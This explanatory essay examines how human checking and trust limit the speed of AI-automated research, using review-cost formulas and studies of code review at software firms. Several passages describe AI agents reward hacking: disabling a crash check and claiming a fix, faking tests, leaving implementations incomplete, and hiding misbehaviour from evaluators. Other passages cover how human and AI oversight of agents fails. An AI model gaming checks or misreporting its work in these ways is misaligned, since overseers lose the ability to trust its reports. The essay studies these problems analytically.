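# How trust in AI systems limits the speed of automated AI research, and whom more trust would speed up

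## The claim that trust sets the speed of automated research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build and study AI systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all aim at it, and they already do much of their technical work through *agents*, language models that write and run code, read the results and continue for hours without further instructions from a person. These agents produce code and experiments faster than people can read them, which has led to an argument that trust now sets the pace of research. If people have to check an agent's work before they rely on it, the pace depends on how much checking they need to do, and a more trustworthy system needs less. Work that makes AI systems better behaved would then also speed up AI research.

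### What agents do in AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (mostly writing code and collecting data), running them, and analysing the results. The agents' share of the work varies considerably by stage and is largest in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Agents also run experiments well when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the training code of a small AI system while still passing its correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

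How well models judge results is less settled. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude compare each model's next step with the human's. The best model won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time, so the choice of moments accounts for much of the 64%.

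People still choose most of the questions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that build benchmarks, the field's standard tests, and found that humans still matter greatly, especially in coming up with ideas. By contrast, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) found that starting agents from human-written ideas did not improve their results, and that the agents' best methods could beat the one-shot ideas of 28 experienced researchers. But people had already chosen the question in that study. The agents were fixing known faults, such as deception and flattery, and their fixes were judged by tests chosen in advance.

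Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026. On the scale Anthropic used, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

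### The argument in five links

Kim argues in *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, a short personal post, that alignment research will be a large part of making automated researchers usable, because research is hard to evaluate and an AI system has many ways to game whatever evaluation scheme people use. Kim cites the precedent of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers proposed it in 2017, and five years later it proved crucial in making language models useful. A commenter made a related argument in 2023 under a post by the researcher Tom Davidson, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

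Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. AI agents produce research work cheaply.
2. People must check that work before they use it.
3. Checking is slow, so it limits how much of the work they can use.
4. Better alignment makes less checking justified.
5. Research therefore speeds up.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of AI and the demand for labor, treats the human capacity for checking as fixed in the short run. Software can check part of the output mechanically, for example by testing whether code runs, and every remaining item takes human time. If agents produce 100 items, software checks 20 of them, and people have time for 40 of the other 80, then 60% of the output is checked. If the agents double their output to 200 items while the staff stays the same, software still handles 20%, but people can check only 40 of the remaining 160 items, so the checked share falls to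 40%.

The model does not cover what happens to the unchecked items. The argument assumes that people leave them unused until they have reason to think the items are safe, and that better alignment provides that reason.

### Trust, and whether a system deserves it

A training run is the computation that turns data into a model. When one crashes, the cause may lie in the data, the code, the hardware or a forgotten change to a setting, and a researcher might ask an AI agent to find it. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally take two to three days.

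*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries, which here means whether the agent could find the flag at all. *Alignment* is the degree to which the system tries to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. A misaligned agent may look for whatever will satisfy the researcher instead of the real cause. *Reliability* is how often the agent completes such tasks correctly, whatever the cause of its failures. *Trust* is people's willingness to use the diagnosis without checking it. *Trustworthiness* is how safe it actually is to do so.

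An agent may be able to find the fault behind a crash and still be dishonest about it. Switching off the check that reports the crash takes less work than finding the cause, and the agent can then claim to have fixed it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task. Bodkin and colleagues list several forms of it, including faked tests and incomplete implementations. A second agent may not catch these hacks, because current research agents do not locate them well enough on HackBench, a benchmark included in *Aligning Autoresearch*.

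An honest agent can still get a diagnosis wrong. It may report in good faith that the run ran out of memory, and the run may even survive a restart, when the real cause is a corrupted batch of data that will crash it again next week. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents with no intention of sabotaging anything are likely to produce safety research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors, and that these errors will probably be harder to find than those in human work. Better alignment helps only partly, because a well-aligned agent would say how unsure it was but could not flag a mistake it didn't suspect.

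A researcher who has seen an agent make twenty good diagnoses and has a deadline on Friday may apply the twenty-first without reading it, even if the agent is no better than it was last month. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this situation and finds that a shortage of time pushes workers who are poor at verifying to delegate without verifying, including some who would otherwise have done the job by hand. The model also covers workers who overestimate what the AI can do. Trust that exceeds trustworthiness is *misplaced trust*. Too little trust wastes time, because a wary researcher may redo every diagnosis from scratch even when the agent is always right.

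Alignment research affects how trustworthy an AI system is, but a laboratory's speed depends on how much people trust the system. For the argument to hold, people must notice that a system has become safer to rely on and then reduce their checking by roughly as much as the improvement warrants. If they check less without any improvement, research still speeds up, at least for a while, but errors accumulate in the results.

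### Two feedback loops

If the argument holds, it matters a great deal which research speeds up. *Capabilities research* is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or the same at lower cost. *Safety research* is meant to make them aligned, or to keep them from doing harm if they are not. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a feedback loop for each. In the capabilities loop, access to increasingly capable AI systems drives further progress in capabilities. In the safety loop, safe access to such systems improves people's ability to handle increasingly capable AI safely. Carlsmith fears that fast, plentiful AI labor will rapidly accelerate the capabilities loop while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labor. Humans would then run out of time to do the safety work, unless little of it is needed or developers hold capabilities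 back.

Checking slows both loops, so more trustworthy agents should speed up both, though whether they would help equally is an open question. Safety may gain more. A company can run capabilities research with agents it doesn't fully trust as long as its models keep improving, but someone who uses an agent to judge whether the next model is safe has to be surer of that agent, and so has more to gain from a trustworthy one. Davidson has also suggested that AI might be more useful for alignment work than for capabilities work, and that runaway capabilities growth may need more computing power than certain types of alignment research do. Chan and colleagues give a reason for the opposite view: safety is harder to measure, and a system that hides its misbehavior makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving at all. The same difficulty would make it hard to know when an agent had earned more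 trust.

If the first automated researchers are misaligned, Kim expects people to catch them fairly easily and dismiss them as useless. Kim would welcome this because it would give society more time to prepare. Kim therefore favors work on alignment benchmarks, which automated researchers could later try to optimize, over methods that mainly make today's systems more useful. This argument depends heavily on people catching the bad work. They may keep using it if flawed research can look as convincing as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* claims.

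### What would break each link

Agents reduce the human time that research takes only if people spend less time specifying and rescuing tasks than they save by delegating them. Comparing human hours per finished result with and without agents would test this. Anthropic's evidence tentatively suggests a large saving. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output as without AI, though the company expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

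People would no longer need to check the work if a company handed review to machines and the rate of serious defects did not rise. Anthropic has begun to do something like this, according to Boris Cherny, who created its coding agent. He told Fortune (2026) that code review became the constraint once Claude wrote the code, and that the company responded with a team of Claude instances. When Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai service, it found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with fields where errors have serious consequences, objects in principle that somebody has to verify the machine's verification. As long as a person is accountable, it argues, this chain of checks ends with a human reviewer whose time is limited.

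Slow checking limits the use of AI output only if people wait for the checks before using it. A company that used more and more agent output while reviewing a shrinking share of it, without slowing down, would be a counterexample to the claim that trust sets the speed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts this outcome. The paper argues that as the cost of producing work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, economic pressure leads to unverified deployment, and hidden risks accumulate. Alignment would then still determine how much goes wrong, but it would have little effect on speed. Carlsmith mentions a more benign possibility, in which humans evaluate automated research as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem, without otherwise delaying the research.

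If review time per delegated task stayed flat while measured misbehavior fell, better alignment would have failed to reduce checking. This could happen because most of the errors had been honest mistakes all along. It could also happen because, as *Flow-by-Flow* argues, human inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors, so verifying a very accurate system can take more work than verifying a mediocre one. A higher volume of work can also outweigh a lower error rate. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half. How far this applies to AI research depends on the task. A laboratory can skip some checks on diagnoses of crashed runs, because a wrong diagnosis often becomes apparent when the run crashes again. But a mistaken judgment that a model is safe to release may go unnoticed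 until the model has done harm.

Less checking speeds up research only if checking was the bottleneck. The main alternative is computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that AI progress requires experiments that use so much computing power that, beyond some point, it cannot speed up without more hardware. A laboratory in that position could halve its review time and still finish no more experiments per month, because the agents would be waiting for chips.

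## How checking caps the AI labor a researcher can use

A researcher who delegates work to an agent still has to explain the task and check the result. A short calculation shows how much this limits what the researcher gets from the agent. The numbers are illustrative, though one is close to a measured value.

Suppose a skilled person would need L hours for a task. The researcher spends s hours specifying it for the agent. Reviewing the result takes a fraction r of the time that doing the task would have taken, so rL hours. The researcher reviews only some of the delegated work, and the *review share* q is the fraction they review. Each task then costs s + q·r·L hours of human time on average. The *output multiplier* m is the number of hours' worth of skilled work the researcher gets for each of those hours:

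m = L / (s + q·r·L)

An eight-hour task might need half an hour of instructions (s = 0.5) and a review that takes a quarter as long as the task (r = 0.25). If the researcher reviews everything (q = 1), the task takes 2.5 hours of their time, so m is 8/2.5 = 3.2. The half hour of instructions matters less as tasks get longer, but review time grows in proportion to the task, so m cannot exceed 1/(q·r) however long the task is.

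| | 8-hour tasks | 40-hour tasks | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All work reviewed (q = 1) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| One fifth reviewed (q = 0.2) | 8.9 | 16 | 20 |

Under full review, lengthening tasks from eight hours to 40 raises m by only 19%, because 10 of the 10.5 human hours on a 40-hour task go to review. Reviewing only a fifth of the work nearly triples m on eight-hour tasks. Doing both raises m fivefold, which is more than the two separate gains multiplied together (about 3.3). This is because, with less review, instructions take up more than half of the human time on an eight-hour task, and a longer task spreads that time over more work. So an agent that can handle week-long tasks helps a researcher much more if they don't have to read everything it does.

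In at least some professional work, r is plausibly about a quarter. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on tasks from many occupations, professionals estimated that the 220 tasks in the main subset took an average of 404 minutes each. Expert graders needed 109 minutes to assess a model's version. That makes r about 0.27 and the ceiling under full review about 3.7. The graders were scoring a benchmark and did not have to rely on the work afterwards, so a real review could take longer.

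The formula leaves out rework, because it assumes that the researcher can use whatever they have reviewed. In *GDPval*, GPT-5 completed tasks about 90 times faster than professionals, but graders preferred its version to the human one only 39% of the time. If a professional reviews each version and redoes the whole task in the other 61% of cases, the speedup drops to 1.12 times. With the older GPT-4o, reviewing and redoing took longer than working by hand. Assuming a full redo is harsh, since graders most often judged GPT-5's losing versions acceptable but weaker. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore gives a range for the speedup, from 1.12 times if every losing version needs a full redo to 3.56 times if they take no time to fix. A better model raises the speedup within this range, but even a perfect, instant model could not exceed 3.7 times while experts review everything at the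 same pace.

Half an hour of instructions may also be too little for a 40-hour task. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a series of decisions and assumes that the agent cannot guess what the person wants in a fixed fraction of them, so the person must spell those out. Instruction time then grows in proportion to the task's length, and longer tasks do not raise m. If instructions always took a sixteenth of the task's length, as in the eight-hour example, reviewing a fifth of the work instead of all of it would still raise m from 3.2 to 8.9, however long the task.

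In one of Liang's simulations, a person puts in 1.05 units of effort per decision when the agent infers nothing about what they want, and 0.06 units when it infers 99% of it. Checking accounts for 0.05 of those 0.06 units. Liang chose these values rather than measuring them, but they illustrate why checking could become nearly all the human effort in delegation as agents get better at understanding what people want.

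Less review may require more careful instructions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that when people stop supervising each step, verification moves to other points. Someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do and which actions need confirmation, then validate the result and repair side effects afterwards. If cutting the review share to a fifth of its earlier level raised specification time from half an hour to two hours, m would be 3.3 on an eight-hour task, hardly better than under full review, but still 10 on a 40-hour task.

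### When a check is worth its cost

By the formula alone, the researcher should review nothing. The reason to review is the cost of the faults that would otherwise get through. Suppose a serious fault costs D hours if nobody notices it, perhaps because colleagues build on a wrong result for weeks, and a review catches such a fault with probability d. If p is the chance that the agent's work contains one, a review saves p·d·D hours on average and costs rL hours. It pays when

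p > rL / (d·D)

Reviewing the eight-hour task takes two hours. If reviews catch 80% of serious faults and a missed fault wastes 50 hours, the researcher should check whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 5%. If a missed fault wastes 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, the threshold falls to 0.125%, or one task in 800. An agent with a 1% fault rate can therefore go unchecked when a missed fault wastes 50 hours, but its fault rate would have to be eight times lower to go unchecked when one wastes 2,000.

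Task length has little effect on this choice if faults are rare and arrive at a steady hourly rate. A 40-hour task takes five times as long to review, which raises the threshold for checking, but it also gives the agent more chances to go wrong. These two effects cancel out, so the researcher should check when the hourly fault rate exceeds r/(d·D). Length does matter if a fault in a longer task does more damage.

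The cost of missed faults belongs in the multiplier too. If the researcher picks work for review at random, each task costs s + q·r·L hours up front and another p·(1 − q·d)·D hours, on average, in later damage. For the eight-hour task with D = 50, that gives:

| Chance of a serious fault | m with all work reviewed | m with one fifth reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
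| 10% | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Cutting review to a fifth raises output by about half when the fault rate is 2%, but lowers it by almost a third when the rate is 10%. Alignment matters here because making serious faults rarer can turn a cut in review from a loss into a gain. A researcher who cuts review too early will still see a multiplier of 8.9 at first, because the repairs come later and may fall to someone else.

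Catching 80% of serious faults may be optimistic. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies of an agent that operates a computer and found that people who checked a detailed record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* reports on one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without an AI system. The clinician got 44.7% fully right alone, the AI got 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's help got 39.5%, in about a third less time. By the paper's model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate is fragile because the clinician with the AI got only one more case right than the AI alone, and the paper presents it only to illustrate how to fit the model to data.

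If d were 0.09, the threshold for reviewing the eight-hour task would rise from 5% to more than 40%. A researcher following the rule would then stop reviewing work that was no safer than before. A low review share can therefore mean either that the agent deserves trust or that reviews catch too little to be worth the time.

Reviewers also tire, so d may fall as they review more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions and becomes more likely to approve without looking as requests pile up. In the model, safety is highest when the agent refers only some of its actions to the person, because routine requests use up attention that dangerous ones need. No human reviewers took part, but if the result holds for people, a laboratory that reviews everything could catch more faults by reviewing somewhat less.

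Researchers could also catch more faults by choosing which work to review. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models a long task as a series of stages, only some of which the person can review, and looks for the schedule that best balances the effort of reviewing against the harm done when the agent drifts from what the person wanted. A researcher who knows where an agent tends to go wrong could catch well over a fifth of the faults by reviewing a fifth of the work. The table above is pessimistic in this respect because it assumes that the work to review is chosen at random.

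Reviewers can also vary how long they look. In Lijo's model, the chance of missing a fault shrinks exponentially with the time spent looking for it, and the best checking time depends on the logarithm of the fault rate. If a fault takes five minutes to find on average, each tenfold drop in the fault rate shortens the best checking time by about 11.5 minutes, until checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, where a missed fault wastes ten hours, checking stops being worthwhile at a fault rate of about 0.85%. Above that rate, a reviewer who cuts checking to the best time for a better agent finishes sooner but lets just as many faults through as before. Lijo finds that this exact pattern breaks down if the chance of missing a fault doesn't shrink exponentially with checking time.

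In the same model, a reviewer who believes the agent is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once later damage is counted. A reviewer who underrates the agent by the same factor loses about seven minutes. This difference favors caution when nobody knows the fault rate well.

Lijo tested the effect on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that could check short financial briefs by looking up figures in company filings. Of the briefs, 30% contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was given this rate, it let none of the wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually looked up nothing and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. The test covered 40 briefs and one model, whose instructions stated the costs of checking and of errors, so it is weak evidence about how people behave.

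### Who decides how much to check

The rule above uses a single figure for the damage from a missed fault, but the person who skips a review often bears only part of that damage. Suppose a missed fault would set a researcher back 50 hours and the laboratory 2,000. With a fault rate of 1%, the researcher has good reason to skip the review, while the laboratory would want every such task checked.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* models this conflict by giving the worker and the institution different stakes in the outcome. The worker chooses to do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result to some degree, or delegate it without checking. Small differences in ability can change whether the worker delegates at all. A laboratory's checking habits might therefore change abruptly when a new model arrives, whereas q can decline smoothly in the simple formula.

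In the model, better AI can also lower the quality of some workers' output. Like a shortage of time, a more capable system can lead workers who are bad at spotting errors to hand over a task they used to do well and not check the result. This can happen even when they judge the AI's ability correctly. The paper discusses paying workers for checking, which makes more of them check but only works if the institution can observe it.

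All these choices require some idea of the fault rate. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes a way for an organization to estimate that rate before it stops reviewing. In the paper's setting, one AI component answers a question and another scores the answer. If the score is too low, the first component tries again, up to a set number of attempts. Experts first grade a sample of the answers that passed. The method then compares many release rules, which differ in the passing score and the number of attempts allowed. It keeps the rules whose error rate is, with high statistical confidence, below a chosen tolerance, and picks the one that appears to release the most answers without human review.

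Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%. As experts graded more answers, the share released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that released any answer with consistently high scores either exceeded the tolerance or released at most 1.3% of the answers. The AI system stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from better evidence of how much it could already be trusted. The amount of grading needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the tolerance.

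About three quarters of the questions still went to the experts. If the experts answer those without help from AI, m cannot exceed about 1.3. An organization also learns little from an average error rate about how much harm each error does. By the rule for the eight-hour task, a 1.2% fault rate is low enough to skip review if a missed fault wastes 50 hours, but about ten times too high if it wastes 2,000.

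*Some Simple Economics of AGI* counts agents' work as useful labor only if the agent can do the task for less than a person's wage and a person can verify the result for less than the task is worth. Any other work that agents do uses up resources without adding to output. The simple formula, by contrast, counts every hour of delegated work, whether or not anyone has checked it.

In the strictest version, where only reviewed work counts, reviewing one fifth of the work on 40-hour tasks would give an m of 3.2, less than the 3.8 from reviewing all of it. So the whole gain from checking less depends on the unreviewed work being good enough to use.

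In the same paper, the cost of verifying a task rises with the expert's wage and with the time until the outcome is known, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment. The cost falls with the expert's experience. But people gain experience partly by doing the routine work that agents are taking over, so the paper warns that automating junior work will leave fewer people able to verify work.

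The simple formula leaves this out because it treats r as fixed. If reviewing an agent's work also teaches the reviewer, a laboratory that cuts its review share now may have slower and less reliable reviewers in a few years. But the paper's argument is about learning by doing the work, and people may learn much less from reading work an agent has done.

### From labor to research speed

A high output multiplier speeds up only the part of research that people can delegate. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when part of it runs faster, gives the effect on the whole. If delegable labor takes up a share f of research time, and that part now takes 1/m of the time it did, the overall speedup is

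S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/m)

S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large m becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from hardware design. If writing candidate designs takes 20% of a project's time, a tool that writes them 20 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast tool would speed it up by a factor of 1.25.

Together, the earlier cut in review and the longer tasks raised m from 3.2 to 16. That increase raises the overall speedup from 1.16 to 1.23 if delegable labor is 20% of research time, from 1.5 to 1.9 if it is 50%, and from 2.2 to 4 if it is 80%. More trustworthy agents therefore speed up researchers most when they can already delegate nearly everything. Other researchers are limited by the time they spend on what they cannot delegate, such as choosing questions or waiting for a large training run to finish.

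Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they might do more of what has become easier, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of one carefully planned one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling that allows for this, based on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of research task can replace another. If AI can do 80% of tasks and no task can replace another, unlimited computing power raises research capacity at most 5 times, the same as Amdahl's limit. If the elasticity is 0.5, which still means that tasks are fairly poor substitutes, the ceiling is 25 times. Human-only work limits research capacity in both cases, but the size of the limit depends heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to measure.

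Coordination, however, limits the speedup from adding agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of AI agents and found that adding agents gave almost no speedup when each step depended on the one before. Even when the work divided easily, the teams' speedup fell significantly short of the law's limit.

These formulas also count hours of work but not hours of waiting. As *Between Spark and Silicon* points out, a faster tool may save no time if its output would just wait longer for a review slot. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from submission to finished review is the average length of a review divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. If reviews average two hours, that comes to 10 hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 40 hours when the reviewer is busy 95%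 of the time. Halving the number of tasks that need review would cut the 40 hours to less than four. Where reviewers are overloaded, less checking could therefore speed up research by much more than the change in m alone would account for.

Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue too, but *Flow-by-Flow* argues that hiring adds capacity linearly at best, while the load on reviewers can compound. Its examples are patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit work, whereas a laboratory can tell its own agents to slow down. But the laboratory's reviewers may have little spare capacity to begin with. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, starts from the premise that large organizations were short of capacity to review code before agents wrote any of it.

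## Evidence on whether human review is the constraint

Software firms are the best place to test whether review limits output, because they adopted agents early and their tools record each step between writing code and releasing it. A developer saves changes in small sets called *commits*, then opens a *pull request*, which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared code. If review is the constraint, agents should increase the number of pull requests much more than the amount of finished software, and changes should wait longer for approval.

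### What happened when software firms adopted agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, looks for this pattern in data from Jellyfish, a company that sells tools for measuring the work of software teams. The data cover more than 700,000 employees at more than 700 firms from 2021 to March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished software by how fast firms completed the features and larger projects listed in their planning tools, and that rate did not change significantly. The features did not become larger or more complex either, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, so firms do not seem to have put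 the extra code into more ambitious work.

Meanwhile, review slowed down. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request, and the share they sent back for corrections nearly doubled. The share of employees who review code rose by 14%. By March 2026, 80% of the firms had some form of AI review, but AI wrote only 23% of the review comments. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review has become the bottleneck.

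The longer wait alone cannot explain the missing features. If a firm merges as many changes each month as its developers submit, a longer review delays each change by three and a half days but leaves the monthly total the same. Delays add up only when each change has to wait for the one before it. A chain of ten such changes would take about five weeks longer. Review could also hold back output if reviewers rejected more of the work, or if developers spent the time they saved on corrections. The rise in corrections suggests that some of the extra code was not ready to use.

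*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single company in more detail, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. Part of this increase came from changes that affected the whole company, so the paper's main estimate of the effect of AI is lower, at 1.46 times. Even that estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

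A public target encourages people to game it, and developers can easily open more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. When Jellyfish turned on AI code review for 18 of its own engineers, they opened more than twice as many pull requests without writing more code. But the developers in He and colleagues' study don't seem to have split their work this way, since their median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the number of new features rose at least as fast as the number of routine changes.

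The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company did not make the extra work wait until someone had time to read it. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became more superficial. Reviewers left written comments on about 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after it. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

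Despite the lighter review, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. But these measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company is nearly a counterexample to the claim that trust determines the speed, because it sped up even though its reviewers could not keep up. Nobody had first established that the agents deserved this much trust, so some of it may have been misplaced.

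AI tools did increase the amount of finished software in the largest study of individual developers, but much less than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%.

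| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code does little to replace the human work needed later. If the same elasticity applied to research, an AI system that could do 80% of research tasks would multiply research capacity by at most about 8.5. The maximum would be 5 under Amdahl's law and 25 with an elasticity of 0.5.

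They also looked at four places to download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose at most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. Reviewing code faster would not solve either problem.

### Where the studies disagree

Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in finished software, while Demirer et al. found a 30% rise in releases. These results may be compatible, because a developer can publish a release without completing a feature, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a rise. Chen and Stratton also studied whole firms, including people who rarely use agents, whereas Demirer et al. studied adopters and relied mostly on public projects. He et al. could not tell how much the extra pull requests accomplished because they had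 no access to the company's planning tools.

The increase in pull requests also varies widely, from 23% across the firms Chen and Stratton studied to 150% among the AI adopters Demirer and colleagues studied. The company that He and colleagues studied was, in their view, a nearly ideal case, because it set no limits on AI spending and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Large firms with a lot of old code may therefore gain less, however quickly they review changes.

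Studies disagree more sharply about whether agents' code needs more correction. The firms Chen and Stratton studied sent back far more pull requests after adopting agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. But at the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes went through no more rounds than other changes of similar size by the same author, though they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. He and colleagues take this as a sign of more careful reviewing, not worse code. However, reviewers at that company were approving more and more changes without comment, and hurried reviewers may ask for fewer corrections than the code needs.

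Slower reviews also can't explain why an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's study found no significant increase in features. Jellyfish described that version, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, in January 2026, and reported that pull requests were then moving through review faster. Jellyfish suggests several other possible explanations, including slow design decisions, cautious use of AI on minor tasks, and too little time for the benefits to appear.

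Other evidence that review is the bottleneck comes from companies that sell tools to relieve it. In a survey by GitLab, 85% of 1,528 software professionals agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. GitLab also reports that work waits for security scans, legal compliance and deployment. LinearB, another vendor, examined 2.7 million pull requests and found that agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* attributes part of the problem to a lack of ownership. If an agent opens a pull request on its own, there may be nobody responsible for getting it approved. A firm could fix that by assigning each change to someone, without hiring reviewers or trusting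 agents more.

### Whether code review resembles research review

Much of AI research is writing code, and the software studies apply fairly directly to that part. A laboratory also has to check whether an experiment measured the right thing and whether its results support the conclusion.

Reviewers can often test code by running it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by how much time they spend on them, with 1 for the most time. Running the code or trying it out ranked higher for changes written by AI (4.91 on average) than for changes written by people (5.98), while writing feedback ranked lower. Running research code again, however, may mean repeating an experiment that takes days and uses expensive chips, and a second run would reproduce any mistake in the experiment's design.

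Research mistakes are also harder to undo. Engineers can often restore the previous version of a product within minutes of a bad change, but if a laboratory adopts a wrong conclusion about how to train its models, other researchers may plan months of experiments around it before anyone notices. In the earlier formulas, research probably has a higher D (the damage from a missed fault) and perhaps a higher r (the time a review takes relative to the task).

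On the other hand, researchers may have to wait for review less often than software developers. Many software firms require approval before a change can go into a product, while a researcher can try out an agent's tentative finding right away and check it later if it looks promising. Evidence from code review therefore probably underestimates the effort of checking research properly and overestimates how often research stops for a check. Long waits would still slow research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

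### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on their own use of agents. These figures relate more closely to research, but outsiders cannot fully check them. Both companies sell agents, so they have an interest in showing that the agents work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of merged code and that the amount of code per engineer has risen eightfold. Reading every line at the old speed would take engineers eight times as many hours, so they must be reading faster, reading a smaller share, or relying more on automated checks. Anthropic does use an automated reviewer, but it expects human review to become the bottleneck, which suggests that it does not think automation has solved the problem.

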